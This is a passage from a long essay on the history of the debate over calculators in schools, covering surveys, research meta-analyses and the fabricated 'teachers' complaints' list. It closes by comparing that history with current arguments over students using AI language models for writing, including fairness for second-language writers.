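The warning would no longer apply once nearly everyone had a working calculator to hand, and this began to happen long before the iPhone. In 1980 Suydam reported that batteries lasted longer and that some calculators were small enough to wear, "nullifying" the arguments about availability. Twenty years before the first iPhone, the mathematics educator Eugene Maier made fun of those arguments in *Paper-and-Pencil Skills 'Impede' Math Progress* (1987). He wrote that solar power had "stilled those ominous voices that warned us about batteries going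 dead", and that a calculator cost little more than a good mechanical pencil. Smartphones completed the change, and the Museum of the History of Science, Oxford, points out that for many people a calculator is now just a free app.

Opposition to calculators continued after the argument about availability had faded. In *Let's Bring Calculators Out of the Closet*, Worth (1986) did not list availability among the three fears that she thought were still keeping calculators out of elementary classrooms. The fears she tried to refute were that pupils would not learn the basics, that they would come to depend on the machine, and that using it required no thought.

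Besides availability, the Scottish committee gave two other reasons for learning the multiplication tables. Someone who remembers that 7 × 9 is 63 has the answer before anyone could key in the question, and someone who knows the tables can also use them backwards, to see that 35 is 7 × 5. Both reasons hold even if everyone carries a calculator. Joseph Hohlfeld, a contributor to the Alberta collection, similarly thought that sums such as 300 × 60 or 10% of $367.50 were easier to do without a machine.

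### What the 1974 poll found

In the poll, 96% of respondents agreed that calculators would allow more realistic applications of mathematics and so increase motivation. One commented that classes would no longer have to avoid "messy real-life situations". But 84% also agreed that speed and accuracy in arithmetic were still essential for many workers and consumers.

Seventy-two percent rejected the idea of giving every seventh grader (aged about 12) a calculator for personal use throughout secondary school. This is the figure that looks most like resistance, but a person could vote against the proposal for several reasons and still want calculators in the classroom. Some may have been objecting to the expense. One respondent thought the cost of buying the machines and replacing lost or damaged ones would be prohibitive. Another wanted to wait a year or two or until students could compute without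 help, and a third wrote that "access at least" should be provided.

When the journal asked whether schools should respond to falling test scores by concentrating on computation until pupils had mastered it, 48% of respondents agreed and 52% disagreed. The journal did not say how many people had answered and called its sample preliminary, so the percentages are only a rough guide to opinion. The comments are more useful because they show what people were worried about.

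### Dependence, and why log tables alarmed nobody

Several respondents feared that pupils would come to rely on calculators. One wrote that they would become "too dependent on the calculator as a crutch", and another that their minds "would get lazy". In *Calculators*, a 1977 review of the arguments and early research, Hauk called this one of the biggest concerns and described it as a fear that children would lose their skill in mental computation or never develop it. Never developing the skill is more serious, since an adult who is rusty at long division can probably recover it faster than a child can learn it for the first time.

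The word "crutch" also came up in December 1974 at a symposium for Chicago teachers sponsored by Rockwell International, which made calculators and lent some to the audience. Max Bell of the University of Chicago answered that the hardest objection to overcome, after cost, was a moral one. People felt it was wrong for arithmetic to suddenly be easy when it had always been hard. Bell attributed this to "a deep streak of puritanism". George Immerzeel of the University of Northern Iowa said that crutches acceptable for adults were acceptable for children too.

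Bell may have been right about some opponents, but he had not answered parents who only wanted to know whether their children would still be able to calculate. He admitted as much a few minutes later, when he said one could hope that calculators would not rot students' minds or take away their ability to do ordinary sums, but "we will have to document this answer by more research".

Immerzeel's reply does not address the fact that the adults who used calculators in 1974 had learned arithmetic first, whereas a seven-year-old had not. The Scottish committee based its position on this difference, and began by asking why earlier aids to calculation had caused so little fuss.

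Schools had used slide rules and tables of logarithms for many years. The committee accepted that these eroded elementary skills and supposed that some of the oldest pupils who used slide rules were "more than a little shaky on long division". Nobody had minded much, because only pupils who were already fairly good at arithmetic could use these tools.

To multiply 7 by 9 with logarithms, a pupil looks up the logarithms of 7 (0.845) and 9 (0.954) and adds them to get 1.799. The pupil then uses the tables to find the number with that logarithm, working out from the 1 before the decimal point that the answer is 63 rather than 6.3 or 630. A child who can do all this will soon see that it is easier to remember 7 × 9. A slide rule is harder still for a beginner because it does not show where the decimal point goes.

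With a calculator, a primary school child can press four keys and get 63 without any skill in arithmetic. The committee considered this the only really new problem calculators had brought. Pupils couldn't use older aids without arithmetical skill, so they had to learn it first. Calculators didn't require that skill, so teachers had to require it themselves. The committee said pupils should use calculators only after reaching "a substantial degree" of arithmetical understanding and competence. It encouraged senior pupils to use them and saw a very limited place for them in primary schools.

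The worry about dependence could go away in two ways. Pupils who learned with calculators might turn out to compute just as well without them, which researchers had already begun to test. Or people might decide that they no longer needed the skill. The Scottish committee took the second possibility seriously and considered it one sum at a time. It thought it would be "quite disastrous" if a generation could not answer 8 × 6 from memory, and extremely disappointing if they could not do 17 + 15 in their heads. But it did not think it important if they had only a general idea of how to multiply 27.48 by 133.72 by hand.

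Maier went much further. After half a century of using mathematics as a student, in industry and as a university teacher, he could think of nothing outside schoolwork that still required written arithmetic. This was one mathematician's experience, and he had presumably become good at arithmetic before he gave it up. But his argument at least addressed the worry about dependence, which the arrival of solar cells did not.

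### Arithmetic as preparation for algebra

In the 1974 poll, 61% of respondents agreed that weakness in computation was a significant barrier to learning mathematical theory and applications. One asked how anyone could learn algebra "as generalized arithmetic without knowing arithmetic".

Factoring may be an example of what that respondent meant. To rewrite x² + 12x + 35 as a product of two brackets, a student looks for two numbers that multiply to 35 and add up to 12. A student who knows the tables in both directions, as the Scottish committee wanted, will think of 5 and 7 at once and write (x + 5)(x + 7). A student with a basic calculator can check that 5 × 7 is 35, but still has to think of trying 5 and 7. Another respondent asked, "What electronic calculator helps factor trinomials?" A trinomial is an expression with three terms, such as x² + 12x + 35.

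In 1974, schools could not buy a calculator that factored algebraic expressions, but later calculators with symbolic algebra could do it. This weakens the argument, but it still has some force. Teachers have students factor partly to help them see how an expression is put together, and a calculator's answer doesn't show whether the student has seen it.

Other respondents doubted the premise. One knew "a brilliant mathematician who cannot do basic computation". Another accepted that computational and mathematical ability went together but doubted that one caused the other, and a third had seen slower students master some difficult theories once they had a calculator. Charles Nelson, a Chicago teacher at the Rockwell symposium, discussed the practical problem of a student who reaches eighth grade without knowing the multiplication tables. The teacher can stop there, or hand over a printed table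 and let the student get on with the rest of the course. Nelson would hand over the table, and he thought of calculators the same way.

He was describing a remedy for students whom earlier teaching had failed, so he could still have thought that most students should learn the tables first. The argument that students need arithmetic for later mathematics would stop holding only if students who had never learned to compute could learn algebra as well as those who had. That depends on how people learn, so making calculators cheaper or smaller doesn't affect the argument.

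### Wrong answers that nobody notices

A slip with pencil and paper often gives an answer that is nearly right, but the Scottish committee observed that errors with any calculating aid tend to be large, since one wrong key can make the result ten times too big. The committee wanted pupils to check answers by estimating them in their heads, and complained that they were unwilling to make even the simplest checks. Hauk also reported that calculator errors tend to be large, though she cited Bell's observation that children accept the results of written sums just as readily as those from a calculator.

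Pendleton's article contains an example, apparently by accident. It opens with Conrad, a second grader in Washington, D.C., who used his father's calculator to work out his age in seconds. He is seven years, three months and five days old, or about 229 million seconds. The article gives the figure as 1.296 billion, which is about 41 years. The mistake may have been Conrad's or the reporter's, but nobody caught it before the article went to press.

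Supporters of calculators shared this concern. Immerzeel, who had used them in teaching for more than ten years, thought that people without basic computational reflexes were badly handicapped because they could not make a quick estimate. Some cheap calculators of the 1970s made errors of their own. The Scottish committee mentioned models that divided 35 by 9, multiplied the result by 9 and displayed 34.99999999, which could disturb a pupil who didn't know why. Manufacturers could fix that fault, but most errors come from the person pressing the keys, and better machines do not prevent those.

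### Pupils without a machine

An audience member at the Rockwell symposium asked what would happen in a class where the school supplied no calculators and some students brought their own. Bell replied that universities had faced this problem and at first tried different solutions. By then, Bell said, they expected any student who needed a calculator to get one, and many arranged discounts or rentals.

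The Scottish committee agreed that a pupil with a calculator had an unfair advantage in an examination, because the pupil would finish sooner and have time to check the results. But it thought people could exaggerate the advantage, because success depended much more on "knowing which sum to do". It saw the unfairness as a reason to supply calculators from the third year of secondary school and "not an argument for banning calculators altogether". The simplest suitable machines cost between £6 and £10, and the committee expected textbooks to cost more than that before long. It predicted that most parents would buy a calculator and that schools would supply the remaining pupils. It was more disturbed that some parents were buying needlessly complicated models because they believed a higher price meant a greater advantage.

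Falling prices weakened the fairness argument, as they did the argument about availability. But it returned with each new kind of calculator that only some families could afford, as exam boards found with graphing calculators. It stops applying permanently only where someone pays to give every pupil the same calculator.

### What an exercise or exam is for

Hohlfeld's most interesting objection was that textbook writers had designed most exercises to give a particular kind of practice to students working by hand. A student who used a calculator would get the answers but miss the practice, and probably would not learn what the exercise was meant to teach. Hohlfeld thought that students would use calculators whenever they could and that teachers often could not stop them, so he wanted new exercises that would teach the same skills to students using calculators. He did not want a permanent ban,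 but he still expected teachers to forbid calculators when they would interfere with a specific aim.

Maier described a fifth-grade teacher who, when someone suggested letting pupils use calculators freely, replied, "But that would destroy my whole program!" Maier agreed that it would, and suspected that much of the talk about basic skills was really anxiety about what to teach instead. That may have been true of some teachers, but the old program could still have had value, depending on what its exercises taught, which was Hohlfeld's question.

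Whether students should have calculators in an exam depends on what the exam is supposed to measure. A calculator spoils a test of computation, but without one, weak computation may hide a student's ability to solve problems. *The Use of the Mini Calculator in the Classroom* (1977), a small survey, found that 67 of 97 teachers would have allowed calculators in public exams for grade 11 and 30 would not. Suydam reports that in the Missouri interviews of 1979, 43% of teachers favored calculators on the problem-solving portions of standardized tests.

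An objection of this kind no longer applies once the teacher or examiner stops wanting to know how well students compute by hand, or finds a way to test it separately. The spread of calculators may influence that decision but cannot settle it, because even when everyone owns a calculator, people can still want to know what a student can do without one.

### What people wanted in 1979

The best evidence of how widely people shared these worries comes from the Priorities in School Mathematics Project, which in 1979 surveyed professionals (educators at every level from primary school to college) and lay people (parents and school board members). The table shows some of the results, as reported by Suydam.

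| Statement about calculators | Professionals agreeing | Lay people agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils should learn written methods before using them | 67% | 88% |
| Pupils may use them to check answers | 93% | 89% |
| Pupils may use them for homework | 66% | 37% |
| Pupils may use them when taking a test | 50% | 22% |
| Slower students may use them | 40% | 19% |
| Schools should give them more emphasis in the 1980s | 54% | 36% |

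Both groups accepted calculators for checking work the pupil had already done. They disagreed most about uses where the calculator might do the work for the pupil, such as homework and tests. Large majorities of both groups wanted pupils to learn written methods first, so the most common position was a skill-first rule. Parents in a separate survey by Totsye Conner took much the same view, with 13% favoring "unrestricted" use in elementary school and 83% favoring "regulated" use.

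In Missouri, 80% of all the teachers thought that children should master the four basic operations before using calculators. This view was more common among teachers of older students, rising from 76% in the primary grades to 89% in senior high school. High school teachers were also the most likely to use calculators in their own lessons. They may have been happy to use calculators with students who could already do arithmetic, while relying on earlier teachers to make sure students had learned it.

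The first premise of the calculator precedent, that schools restricted calculators for fear that pupils would lose skills, is therefore right about the fear. But most people who had this fear wanted to delay calculator use. By 1979, hardly anyone surveyed objected to pupils using a calculator to check a sum they had finished.

### Plato and the invented complaints

The calculator debate included its own argument from precedent. In December 1976, Edwin Hopkins compared calculators to writing in "A Modest Proposal Concerning the Use of Hand Calculators in Schools," published in the *Arithmetic Teacher* and summarized by Hauk the following year. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which the god Theuth offers the invention of writing to the Egyptian king Thamus, who objects that people who rely on it will stop using their memories.

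Hopkins conceded that Thamus was partly right. Memorizing and reciting did decline, but readers gained access to far more literature than anyone could have memorized. He expected that calculators would similarly reduce practice in computation but leave more time for complicated word problems and mathematical theory. He responded to the complaint that calculators do not teach the meaning of arithmetic by saying that pupils can also carry out written methods without understanding them.

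Hopkins's argument is more careful than most later versions of the calculator precedent. He said that writing had brought a loss and a larger gain, rather than treating its acceptance as proof that the fear had been baseless. Anyone who applies his argument to another tool has to show that its gain also exceeds its loss, and cannot do so by citing writing.

A much more popular list of precedents is fake. It consists of six complaints supposedly made by American teachers' and parents' organizations between 1703 and 1950. *What do you mean, someone made them up* (Clay, 2012) reproduces it on slides. In the 1703 entry, teachers complain that students depend on slates and can no longer prepare bark for their calculations. In the 1815 entry, a principals' association complains that students depend on paper and asks, "What will they do when they run out of paper?" The later complaints are about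 ink, store-bought ink, fountain pens and ballpoint pens. People share the list to suggest that teachers have always made such complaints and have always been wrong.

Gene Zirkel, who taught at Nassau Community College in New York, made up all six quotations. He published them in the fall of 1978 in *The MATYC Journal*, a magazine for mathematics teachers at two-year colleges, where he was the humor editor. *Students Today Depend on Paper Too Much, Don't Know How to Write* (LaCapria, 2019) reports that the website Quote Investigator traced the list to him in 2012 and that he confirmed he had invented it. He had not meant to deceive anyone, but a newspaper was treating the quotations as genuine by 1988, and the one dated 1815 was still circulating on Facebook in 2019.

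The text itself looked suspicious. A blogger who looked into the 1815 quotation in 2014 thought its sentences were too short and informal for the period, and doubted that school principals then had their own publication. The blogger also noted that most boys in Boston's public schools had learned handwriting and arithmetic with ink and paper as early as the Revolution, so paper was not new in 1815. The entries also fit together too neatly, with each generation defending what an earlier one had deplored.

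A similar joke had appeared earlier in Creative Computing's *A Fable* (1977, reprinted from 1972), in which a student in an age of pure memorization explains to a puzzled teacher that he has invented the pencil. Zirkel was writing for mathematics teachers during the argument about calculators and probably had it in mind. If so, he chose the complaints that were easiest to mock. Three of his six are about running out of something or breaking it, like the warning about dead calculator batteries, and the rest are about extravagance or lost skills such as sharpening a pencil with a penknife. None of his invented teachers worries that students who write on paper will understand less arithmetic.

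## What calculators did to students' skills

By 1978, when Zirkel invented his complaints, researchers had spent several years testing a real complaint, that pupils who used calculators would lose their arithmetic skills or never learn them. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance* (Roberts, 1980) reviewed 34 of their studies and described the usual design, in which one or more classes used calculators in mathematics lessons, other classes did not, and all the pupils took a test before and after.

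Some researchers allowed calculators on the final test, which measured assisted performance. Others took them away, which showed whether pupils' own arithmetic had suffered.

The experiments were usually small and short. *Effectiveness of using hand-held calculators for learning decimal quantities* covered 175 sixth graders (aged about 11 or 12) in six classes at two schools. Four classes had calculators and two had only pencil and paper. All six studied the same material for 30 to 50 minutes a day over 25 days.

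### Effect sizes and how to pool them

The first reviewers mostly counted how many results favored each side. Suydam collected 75 studies, which contained more than 95 comparisons between pupils taught with and without calculators. Barton reports in *What Does the Research Say about Achievement of Students* that 43 comparisons favored the calculator group, 5 favored the other group, and 47 found no significant difference, meaning any difference was small enough to be due to chance.

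This count is less reassuring than it looks, because "no significant difference" can mean either that calculators had no effect or that the study had too few pupils to detect one. The count also treats a tiny advantage and a huge one as equal.

An effect size measures how large the difference was. Suppose two groups take a written arithmetic test with 40 questions. The pupils who learned with calculators average 26 correct answers and the others average 24. The standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average, is 8 questions. The effect size is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation:

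(26 − 24) / 8 = 0.25

If the scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil in the calculator group did better than about 60% of the other group. A negative effect size would mean the calculator group did worse. Because effect sizes are measured in standard deviations rather than in questions answered correctly, researchers can compare this result with one from a test of 80 questions or from a different grade.

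A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes from many studies, usually giving more weight to larger studies because chance affects their results less. If a study of 40 pupils found an effect of 0.30 and a study of 160 found 0.05, weighting by the number of pupils gives an average of 0.10, while weighting the studies equally gives 0.175. The researcher can also average separately for each age group, or for tests with and without calculators, if there are enough studies of each kind.

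### The two main meta-analyses

Ray Hembree carried out the first large meta-analysis of calculators for a doctorate at the University of Tennessee, and published it with his supervisor, Donald Dessart, in 1986. It drew 529 effect sizes from 79 research reports on pupils' achievement and attitudes (Hembree, 1984, *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*). The reports, mostly doctoral dissertations, covered grades 3 to 9 best and had very little on younger children.

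Ellington (2000), a later student of Dessart's, updated the work in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes*, using Hembree's method on 53 studies from 1984 onwards. The version published in 2003 had 54. The shared method makes Ellington's analysis easy to compare with the earlier one, but any weakness in the method probably affects both.

Hodgen, Foster and colleagues wrote the review *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (2018) for the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that assesses research on teaching. The review sets out the main results side by side.

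| Meta-analysis | What the researchers measured | Calculators allowed in the test? | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hembree and Dessart | Calculation skills | No | 0.14 |
| Hembree and Dessart | Calculation skills, grade 4 | No | −0.15 |
| Hembree and Dessart | Calculation skills, low attainers | No | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Ellington | Computation | No | −0.02 |
| Ellington | Computation and related skills together | No | 0.17 |
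| Ellington | Computation | Yes | 0.41 |
| Ellington | Computation and related skills together | Yes | 0.32 |

On the imaginary 40-question test, Hembree and Dessart's overall effect of 0.14 equals about one extra correct answer. Ellington's effect of −0.02 for computation equals a sixth of a question fewer, a negligible difference. Her effect of 0.41 with calculators allowed equals a little over three extra correct answers.

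Pupils who had learned with calculators did clearly better when they could use them (0.41). When tested without them, which shows the skill they had retained, they computed about as well as pupils who had never had calculators in lessons (−0.02).

The two analyses agree less about which pupils benefit. Ellington writes that Hembree found gains in written skills among pupils of average ability, and neither gains nor harm among the weakest and strongest. In her own analysis, the weakest pupils did gain. Neither analysis included many studies of weak pupils, so it would be rash to base a policy for them on these figures.

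Both found that pupils who used calculators liked mathematics more. Roberts had found no support for a general improvement in attitudes, and only minimal support for the idea that calculators helped pupils understand concepts. Calculators seem to have improved scores more readily than understanding.

### The exception in fourth grade

Hembree found the opposite for fourth grade, when pupils are 9 or 10. He wrote in his dissertation that sustained calculator use in that grade "appears to damage students' basic skills". The 1986 article used slightly milder language, calling sustained use by average fourth graders "counterproductive with regard to basic skills", in a passage quoted in McCauliff's *The Calculator in the Elementary Classroom*. People who cite the article as proof that calculators are harmless often omit this finding.

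The effect was small, about one question in 40, and did not appear in all of the pupils' work. Barton notes that average fourth graders with calculators were better at solving problems than those without, and that calculators had no apparent effect on weak or strong fourth graders on either measure.

The result might have been due to chance. Hodgen and colleagues list only seven studies behind the figure. If calculators made no difference at any age, a researcher who checked seven grades separately would still have about a 30% chance of finding at least one significant result. A 1996 update by Brian Smith, which Barton also summarizes, found no significant difference in overall achievement in fourth grade. Ellington found that calculators neither helped nor hindered average pupils up to eighth grade.

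But a real effect is also plausible, because fourth graders are often still learning their multiplication facts, and a calculator can supply an answer before the child has tried to remember it. Danielle McNamara tested a similar idea at the University of Colorado in the mid-1990s, in an experiment that McCauliff describes.

Elementary school children took a test of simple multiplication, practiced, took a second test immediately afterward, and took a third two weeks later. They had calculators during practice but not during the tests. In practice, one group saw the calculator's answer before writing anything down, while the other had to work out and write down an answer before seeing the calculator's.

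McNamara was looking for the generation effect, the tendency to remember information better after producing it than after reading it. The children who read the answers finished their practice in about half the time and still learned a moderate amount. After two weeks, though, they had become slower at answering, while the children who had produced their own answers had not.

The more successful group also used calculators, so this result is not strong evidence against them. McNamara concluded that their value for young children depended on how they were used and how far the children's basic skills had developed. The first group may also have forgotten more simply because it had practiced for half as long. A school with limited time might reasonably want to know what those children could have done with the time they saved.

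Later research supports the same order of teaching. Bethany Rittle-Johnson, a psychologist at Vanderbilt, and Alexander Kmicikewycz concluded that children should first learn to calculate answers themselves. After that, Rittle-Johnson said, using calculators was "a fine thing to do, even for basic multiplication facts" (Vanderbilt University, *Calculator + math skills = A-OK*, 2008).

### Children who had calculators from the age of six

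A project in England did nearly the opposite of what a skill-first rule would require and seems to have worked, so such a rule doesn't follow naturally from these experiments. The Calculator-Aware Number (CAN) project began in 1986 under the mathematics educator Hilary Shuard. Its pupils had calculators to explore from the age of 6, and their teachers never taught them the standard written methods of arithmetic.

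Foxman and Duffin report that many of the children met decimals and negative numbers much earlier than usual. A child who subtracts 8 from 5 on a calculator gets −3 and may well ask what it means, even if negative numbers are not on that year's timetable. The children also developed skill in mental arithmetic while using calculators. Duffin was the project's evaluator, so this account is not independent, but a later study gives it some support.

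In 1998 Kenneth Ruthven compared pupils who had gone through primary school in former CAN schools with pupils from other schools. According to Hodgen and colleagues' summary, the CAN pupils understood arithmetic better and were more fluent at it. They also used calculators less often and did mental arithmetic more often.

Ruthven's explanation is the teaching that accompanied the calculator. CAN schools taught children to break numbers into convenient parts, which the children called "smashing up". To multiply 27 by 6, a pupil might work out 20 × 6 and 7 × 6, then add the results. Teachers also expected pupils to decide responsibly when they needed a calculator. In the other schools, pupils had daily rounds of "quickfire calculation", from which they learned to do mental arithmetic quickly or give up. Their teachers concentrated on approved written methods, and pupils had little practice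 in deciding when to use a calculator.

The calculator may therefore deserve little of the credit. Any school that taught mental arithmetic as thoughtfully might have had similar results without calculators. The CAN schools had also agreed to take part, and they received support that ordinary schools did not. Still, the project shows that early access to calculators need not prevent children from becoming good at arithmetic.

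A similar four-year project in six schools in Melbourne, Australia, had a stronger design because it included comparison groups without calculators from the start. According to McCauliff, children with long experience of calculators did better overall on a wide range of questions, and the researchers saw no sign that the children relied on calculators at the expense of other methods.

### How often, and for how long

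CAN pupils decided for themselves when to use a calculator, but their teachers had also taught them mental methods and expected them to choose responsibly. There is much less evidence about free calculator use in ordinary schools without that kind of teaching. It comes mostly from surveys, and for younger children it is not very encouraging.

Hodgen compared countries in TIMSS 2007, an international test of mathematics and science. Pupils aged 9 or 10 scored significantly lower in countries that allowed unrestricted calculator use than in countries that restricted or banned it. Pupils aged 13 or 14 scored higher in the unrestricted countries than in countries with a ban. A separate English research program found lower attainment both where primary pupils hardly ever had access to calculators and where they had access on most days.

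None of this proves that frequent use lowers scores. Countries differ in much more than their calculator rules, and a teacher may hand out calculators more often to a class that is already struggling. Foxman and Duffin found little or no correlation in earlier international comparisons between a country's calculator use and its mathematics scores. They also noted that higher scorers in England usually had more experience with calculators, but thought this could be because more affluent children had more access to them.

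Hodgen and colleagues nonetheless used the whole body of evidence to recommend that primary pupils use calculators, though not every day, and that secondary pupils have more frequent and unrestricted access. They rated the evidence on calculators as strong, but the pooled studies end in 2002, before most pupils carried smartphones with calculators.

The Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* gives an example of the kind of use the reviewers had in mind. Before keying in 4271.3 × 289.6, pupils should work out that the answer is roughly 4000 × 300, or 1,200,000. If the display then shows about 123,000, they will know that they pressed a wrong key. This is the estimating habit that the Scottish committee had wanted in 1977, and it requires some arithmetic.

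A more basic limit is that teachers in most of the experiments added calculators to ordinary lessons, where pupils still practiced arithmetic by hand. Hembree's conclusion was about calculators used "in concert with traditional mathematics instruction". In 1987 the Los Angeles Times described a school like this, Hoover Elementary in Santa Ana, California. Its fourth graders used calculators to work out the bill for an imaginary meal at Denny's, including tax and tip, but the school also gave a weekly speed test in basic arithmetic, with prizes for the best scores. If those children kept up their skills, the speed test may be part of the reason.

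Most American children had access to a calculator by about 1980, so many pupils in the "no calculator" comparison classes could presumably have used one for homework. The studies therefore compared different ways of running a lesson and could not compare a generation with calculators to one without them.

These studies also provide little evidence about long-term effects. Most of those Ellington pooled tested pupils as soon as the teaching ended. She had too little data to establish firmly whether pupils kept their skills, and not enough to analyze whether they could apply them in other subjects. Nearly all of this research would have missed a loss that appeared only after several years of steady use. The Australian project and Ruthven's follow-up are valuable mainly because they examined children who had used calculators for years.

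The effects of graphing calculators and computer algebra are also hard to separate from those of the teaching that came with them. Barton reviewed 52 studies of these tools in algebra and calculus courses, from beginning algebra to college. On understanding of concepts, 66 results favored students who used the technology and 2 favored those who did not. On written procedures, 9 results favored each side and 33 showed no difference. But most of the studies that tried to isolate the technology, by giving both groups the same curriculum, homework and exams, found no significant difference in overall achievement, so new lessons may explain much of the gains.

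### The argument in California

The Californians who wanted calculators out of the early grades had concerns that these averages do not fully resolve. Diane Hunsaker, a California mathematics teacher, wrote in Newsweek in 1997 that students who use a calculator to finish a long division do not understand the principle of division. Tom Loveless, then at Harvard, said that young children simply had to memorize some basic facts, and that teachers were complaining about pupils in third, fourth and fifth grade. Education World's *Educators Battle Over Calculator Use* quotes both. Saxon had argued similarly ten years earlier, saying he could give three-fourths of any number because he had "worked it out over and over".

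Lee Stiff, president of the NCTM from 2000 to 2002, replied that critics were presenting the worst examples of calculator use as standard practice. He wanted better preparation for teachers rather than a ban, and he cited a 1992 update by Hembree and Dessart. He said it showed that using calculators appropriately in lessons improved the written skills of pupils at every level of ability. That claim goes further than Hembree's original analysis, which found such gains only for average pupils, and not in fourth grade.

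The dispute was still going in 2005, when a report from the Thomas B. Fordham Foundation called "excessive emphasis on calculators" one of the most debilitating trends in state mathematics standards. Chval, Reys and Teuscher (2006), in *What Is the Focus and Emphasis on Calculators*, checked the standards. They counted about 14,600 goals in the 31 state documents that mentioned calculators or technology in their goals for particular grades. Only 396 of the goals, or less than 3%, mentioned either, and more than half of those were for grades 6 to 8. This is a fair answer to the charge about the documents, but it doesn't measure how often teachers handed out calculators.

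California's own framework of that year did not mention calculators in its goals for the grades before sixth. It said extensive reliance on them conflicted with the practice young children needed, but endorsed them for older students who were ready to use them well. The fourth-grade result slightly supports that policy. The CAN and Melbourne projects are evidence against the idea that young children must avoid calculators altogether.

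Much of the disagreement arose because the two sides were describing different uses of calculators. Hunsaker described students who used a calculator instead of learning to divide, whereas the researchers had mostly studied classes in which the teacher went on teaching arithmetic. They found that calculators used within planned teaching mostly did no harm to written skills and sometimes helped a little. Nobody established that unrestricted use was harmless without such teaching, so a teacher who had seen it go badly was not contradicting the research.

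Foxman and Duffin concluded in 1997 that schools had two proven ways to help children become good with numbers. They could develop mental arithmetic before allowing calculators, or develop the two together from an early age, as CAN had done. Both took deliberate teaching, and neither was widely used in Britain.

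## The case for following the calculator's path

Foxman and Duffin's two ways of teaching arithmetic closely resemble two positions in the argument over AI. Some people who cite the calculator want students to write with language models from the start, and teachers to change what they teach. Others want students to learn to write alone before they get any help. Both groups can find support in the calculator's history.

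### Writing with AI from the start

The *Scientific American* opinion essay *AI Can Transform the Classroom Just Like the Calculator* uses the calculator precedent to make the fullest case for accepting AI. It cites the 1974 poll as an example of early resistance to calculators, then argues that tools, lessons and tests change together, and that calculators broadened mathematics teaching because teachers rethought all three.

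Countryman and Wilson gave a good example of this in 1991. Textbook problems about cube roots kept using 8, 27, 64 and 125, because the arithmetic for any other number would have obscured the idea. With a calculator, a teacher could use whatever number the problem called for. On the acceptance view, a language model would similarly take over routine prose and leave students more time for ideas. The Scientific American essay recommends that teachers stop seeing the college essay as "the pinnacle of learning" and set a wider range of creative and analytical work. It also predicts that AI will make reading and writing easier for students with learning disabilities. It offers no data for its boldest claim, that today's high school students understand graphing calculators and computers better than engineering undergraduates did a generation ago.

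The College Board republished Countryman and Wilson's article in 2023 with an introduction suggesting that readers could replace "calculator" with "ChatGPT" in a passage about removing drudgery. The introduction said that nobody could yet know AI's full effect, but that banning the technology completely, or pretending it did not exist, was the surest way to the worst outcomes.

The 1991 article also rejects a skill-first rule. The two teachers thought everyone should be able to do single-digit sums, multiply by ten and estimate in their heads, but considered it "unwise" to make students prove this before using a calculator. They preferred to teach students to judge whether the calculator's answers were reasonable as they used it.

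A more recent supporter is Jackson (2026), a mathematician at the University of Maine at Farmington, who wrote *The Great AI Panic of 2026* in response to newspaper readers who wanted colleges to bring back handwritten exams. He imagines setting fifty algebra problems that software can solve. Technology has threatened assignments that test whether students can produce answers since at least the 1970s, he writes, and if he wanted to see whether they could reason, he should test their reasoning more directly. He accepts that supervised exams are sometimes useful, but he thinks students should mostly show what they can do with the tools that graduates use.

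Jackson also lists earlier alarms about writing, printing, calculators and the internet. Baule (2026), in *Beyond the Panic*, advises school leaders to study the history of such alarms before turning to blocking software. Lists like these tend to leave out the technologies that schools tried and dropped, so they cannot show that alarm is usually mistaken. Jackson's point about the fifty problems is stronger because it would hold even if every earlier alarm had been justified.

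Supporters of acceptance also doubt that a ban would stop students from using chatbots. They expect students to hide their use, which would keep teachers from seeing and correcting bad habits. *Beyond detection* (Sun, 2026) used screen recordings, drafts and interviews to study five Chinese students writing in English. The students used AI to brainstorm, plan, revise and occasionally draft, and they adjusted each use to the risk that an AI-text detector would flag it. To lower that risk, they moved between ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and their own paraphrasing. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but these students put effort into disguise that could have gone into their writing.

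In *Is It Hypocrisy When Teachers Use AI but Students Can't?*, Ross (2026) argues that the difficulty of enforcing blanket bans strengthens the case for guided, open use. Michigan Public (2026) carried a student's account of a class that worked this way. Students brought their own ideas and outlines, gave their drafts to a chatbot, recorded its suggestions and explained why they had accepted or rejected each one. The professor called the principle the "friend test" because a student might ask a friend to comment on a paper but wouldn't make the friend write it.

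### Fairness to second-language writers

Calculators raised a question of fairness because some families could not afford them. Language models raise the same question, but they also help some people work around an existing disadvantage.

Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023), in *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, surveyed 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities. Among researchers who had published only one paper in English, those from countries with moderate English proficiency took about 51% longer to write a paper than native speakers did, and those from countries with low proficiency took about 30% longer. In the moderate-proficiency group, 38% had had a paper rejected because of its English, as had 36% of the low-proficiency group and 14% of native speakers. About 43% of each non-native group said that journals asked them to improve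 their English often or more frequently, compared with 3% of native speakers.

A language model can correct a manuscript in minutes, at little or no cost. *AI in transplantation*, a medical article, calls it "a meaningful equalizer" for authors who are not native speakers. A contributor to The EvoLLLution who speaks English as a second language asks whether institutions judge people's ideas or only how closely their speech and writing match the dominant style. The same question comes up in misconduct cases. Aformeziem (2026), in *Catching the wrong students*, describes a student in England who explained to a panel that, as a second-language speaker, they had used Google to find synonyms. The panel wrote this down as a confession to using AI for paraphrasing, and the ombudsman later upheld part of the student's complaint.

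Scientists in this position do seem to be using the tools. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) gives its main finding in its title. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) found that first authors were more often based outside English-speaking settings on papers written with AI assistance than on older papers or recent ones written without it. The paper suggests AI may be lowering a barrier, but leaves the overall effect on fairness open because access to the best tools is uneven.

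The tools also have drawbacks for the people they help. In *AI Will Empower Non-Native English Writers to Master “Standard Academic English”*, Alice Gruber (2026) argues that language models push everyone toward standard American English, and that some tools "correct" sentences that were fine, which a second-language writer may not notice. In *AI-mediated translation presents two possible futures for academic publishing*, Amano, Bowker and Burton-Jones (2025) point out that if journals continue to publish exclusively in English, only authors who aren't fluent will have to pay for the tools and risk a mistranslation. They would rather have journals publish in any language and let readers use AI to translate.

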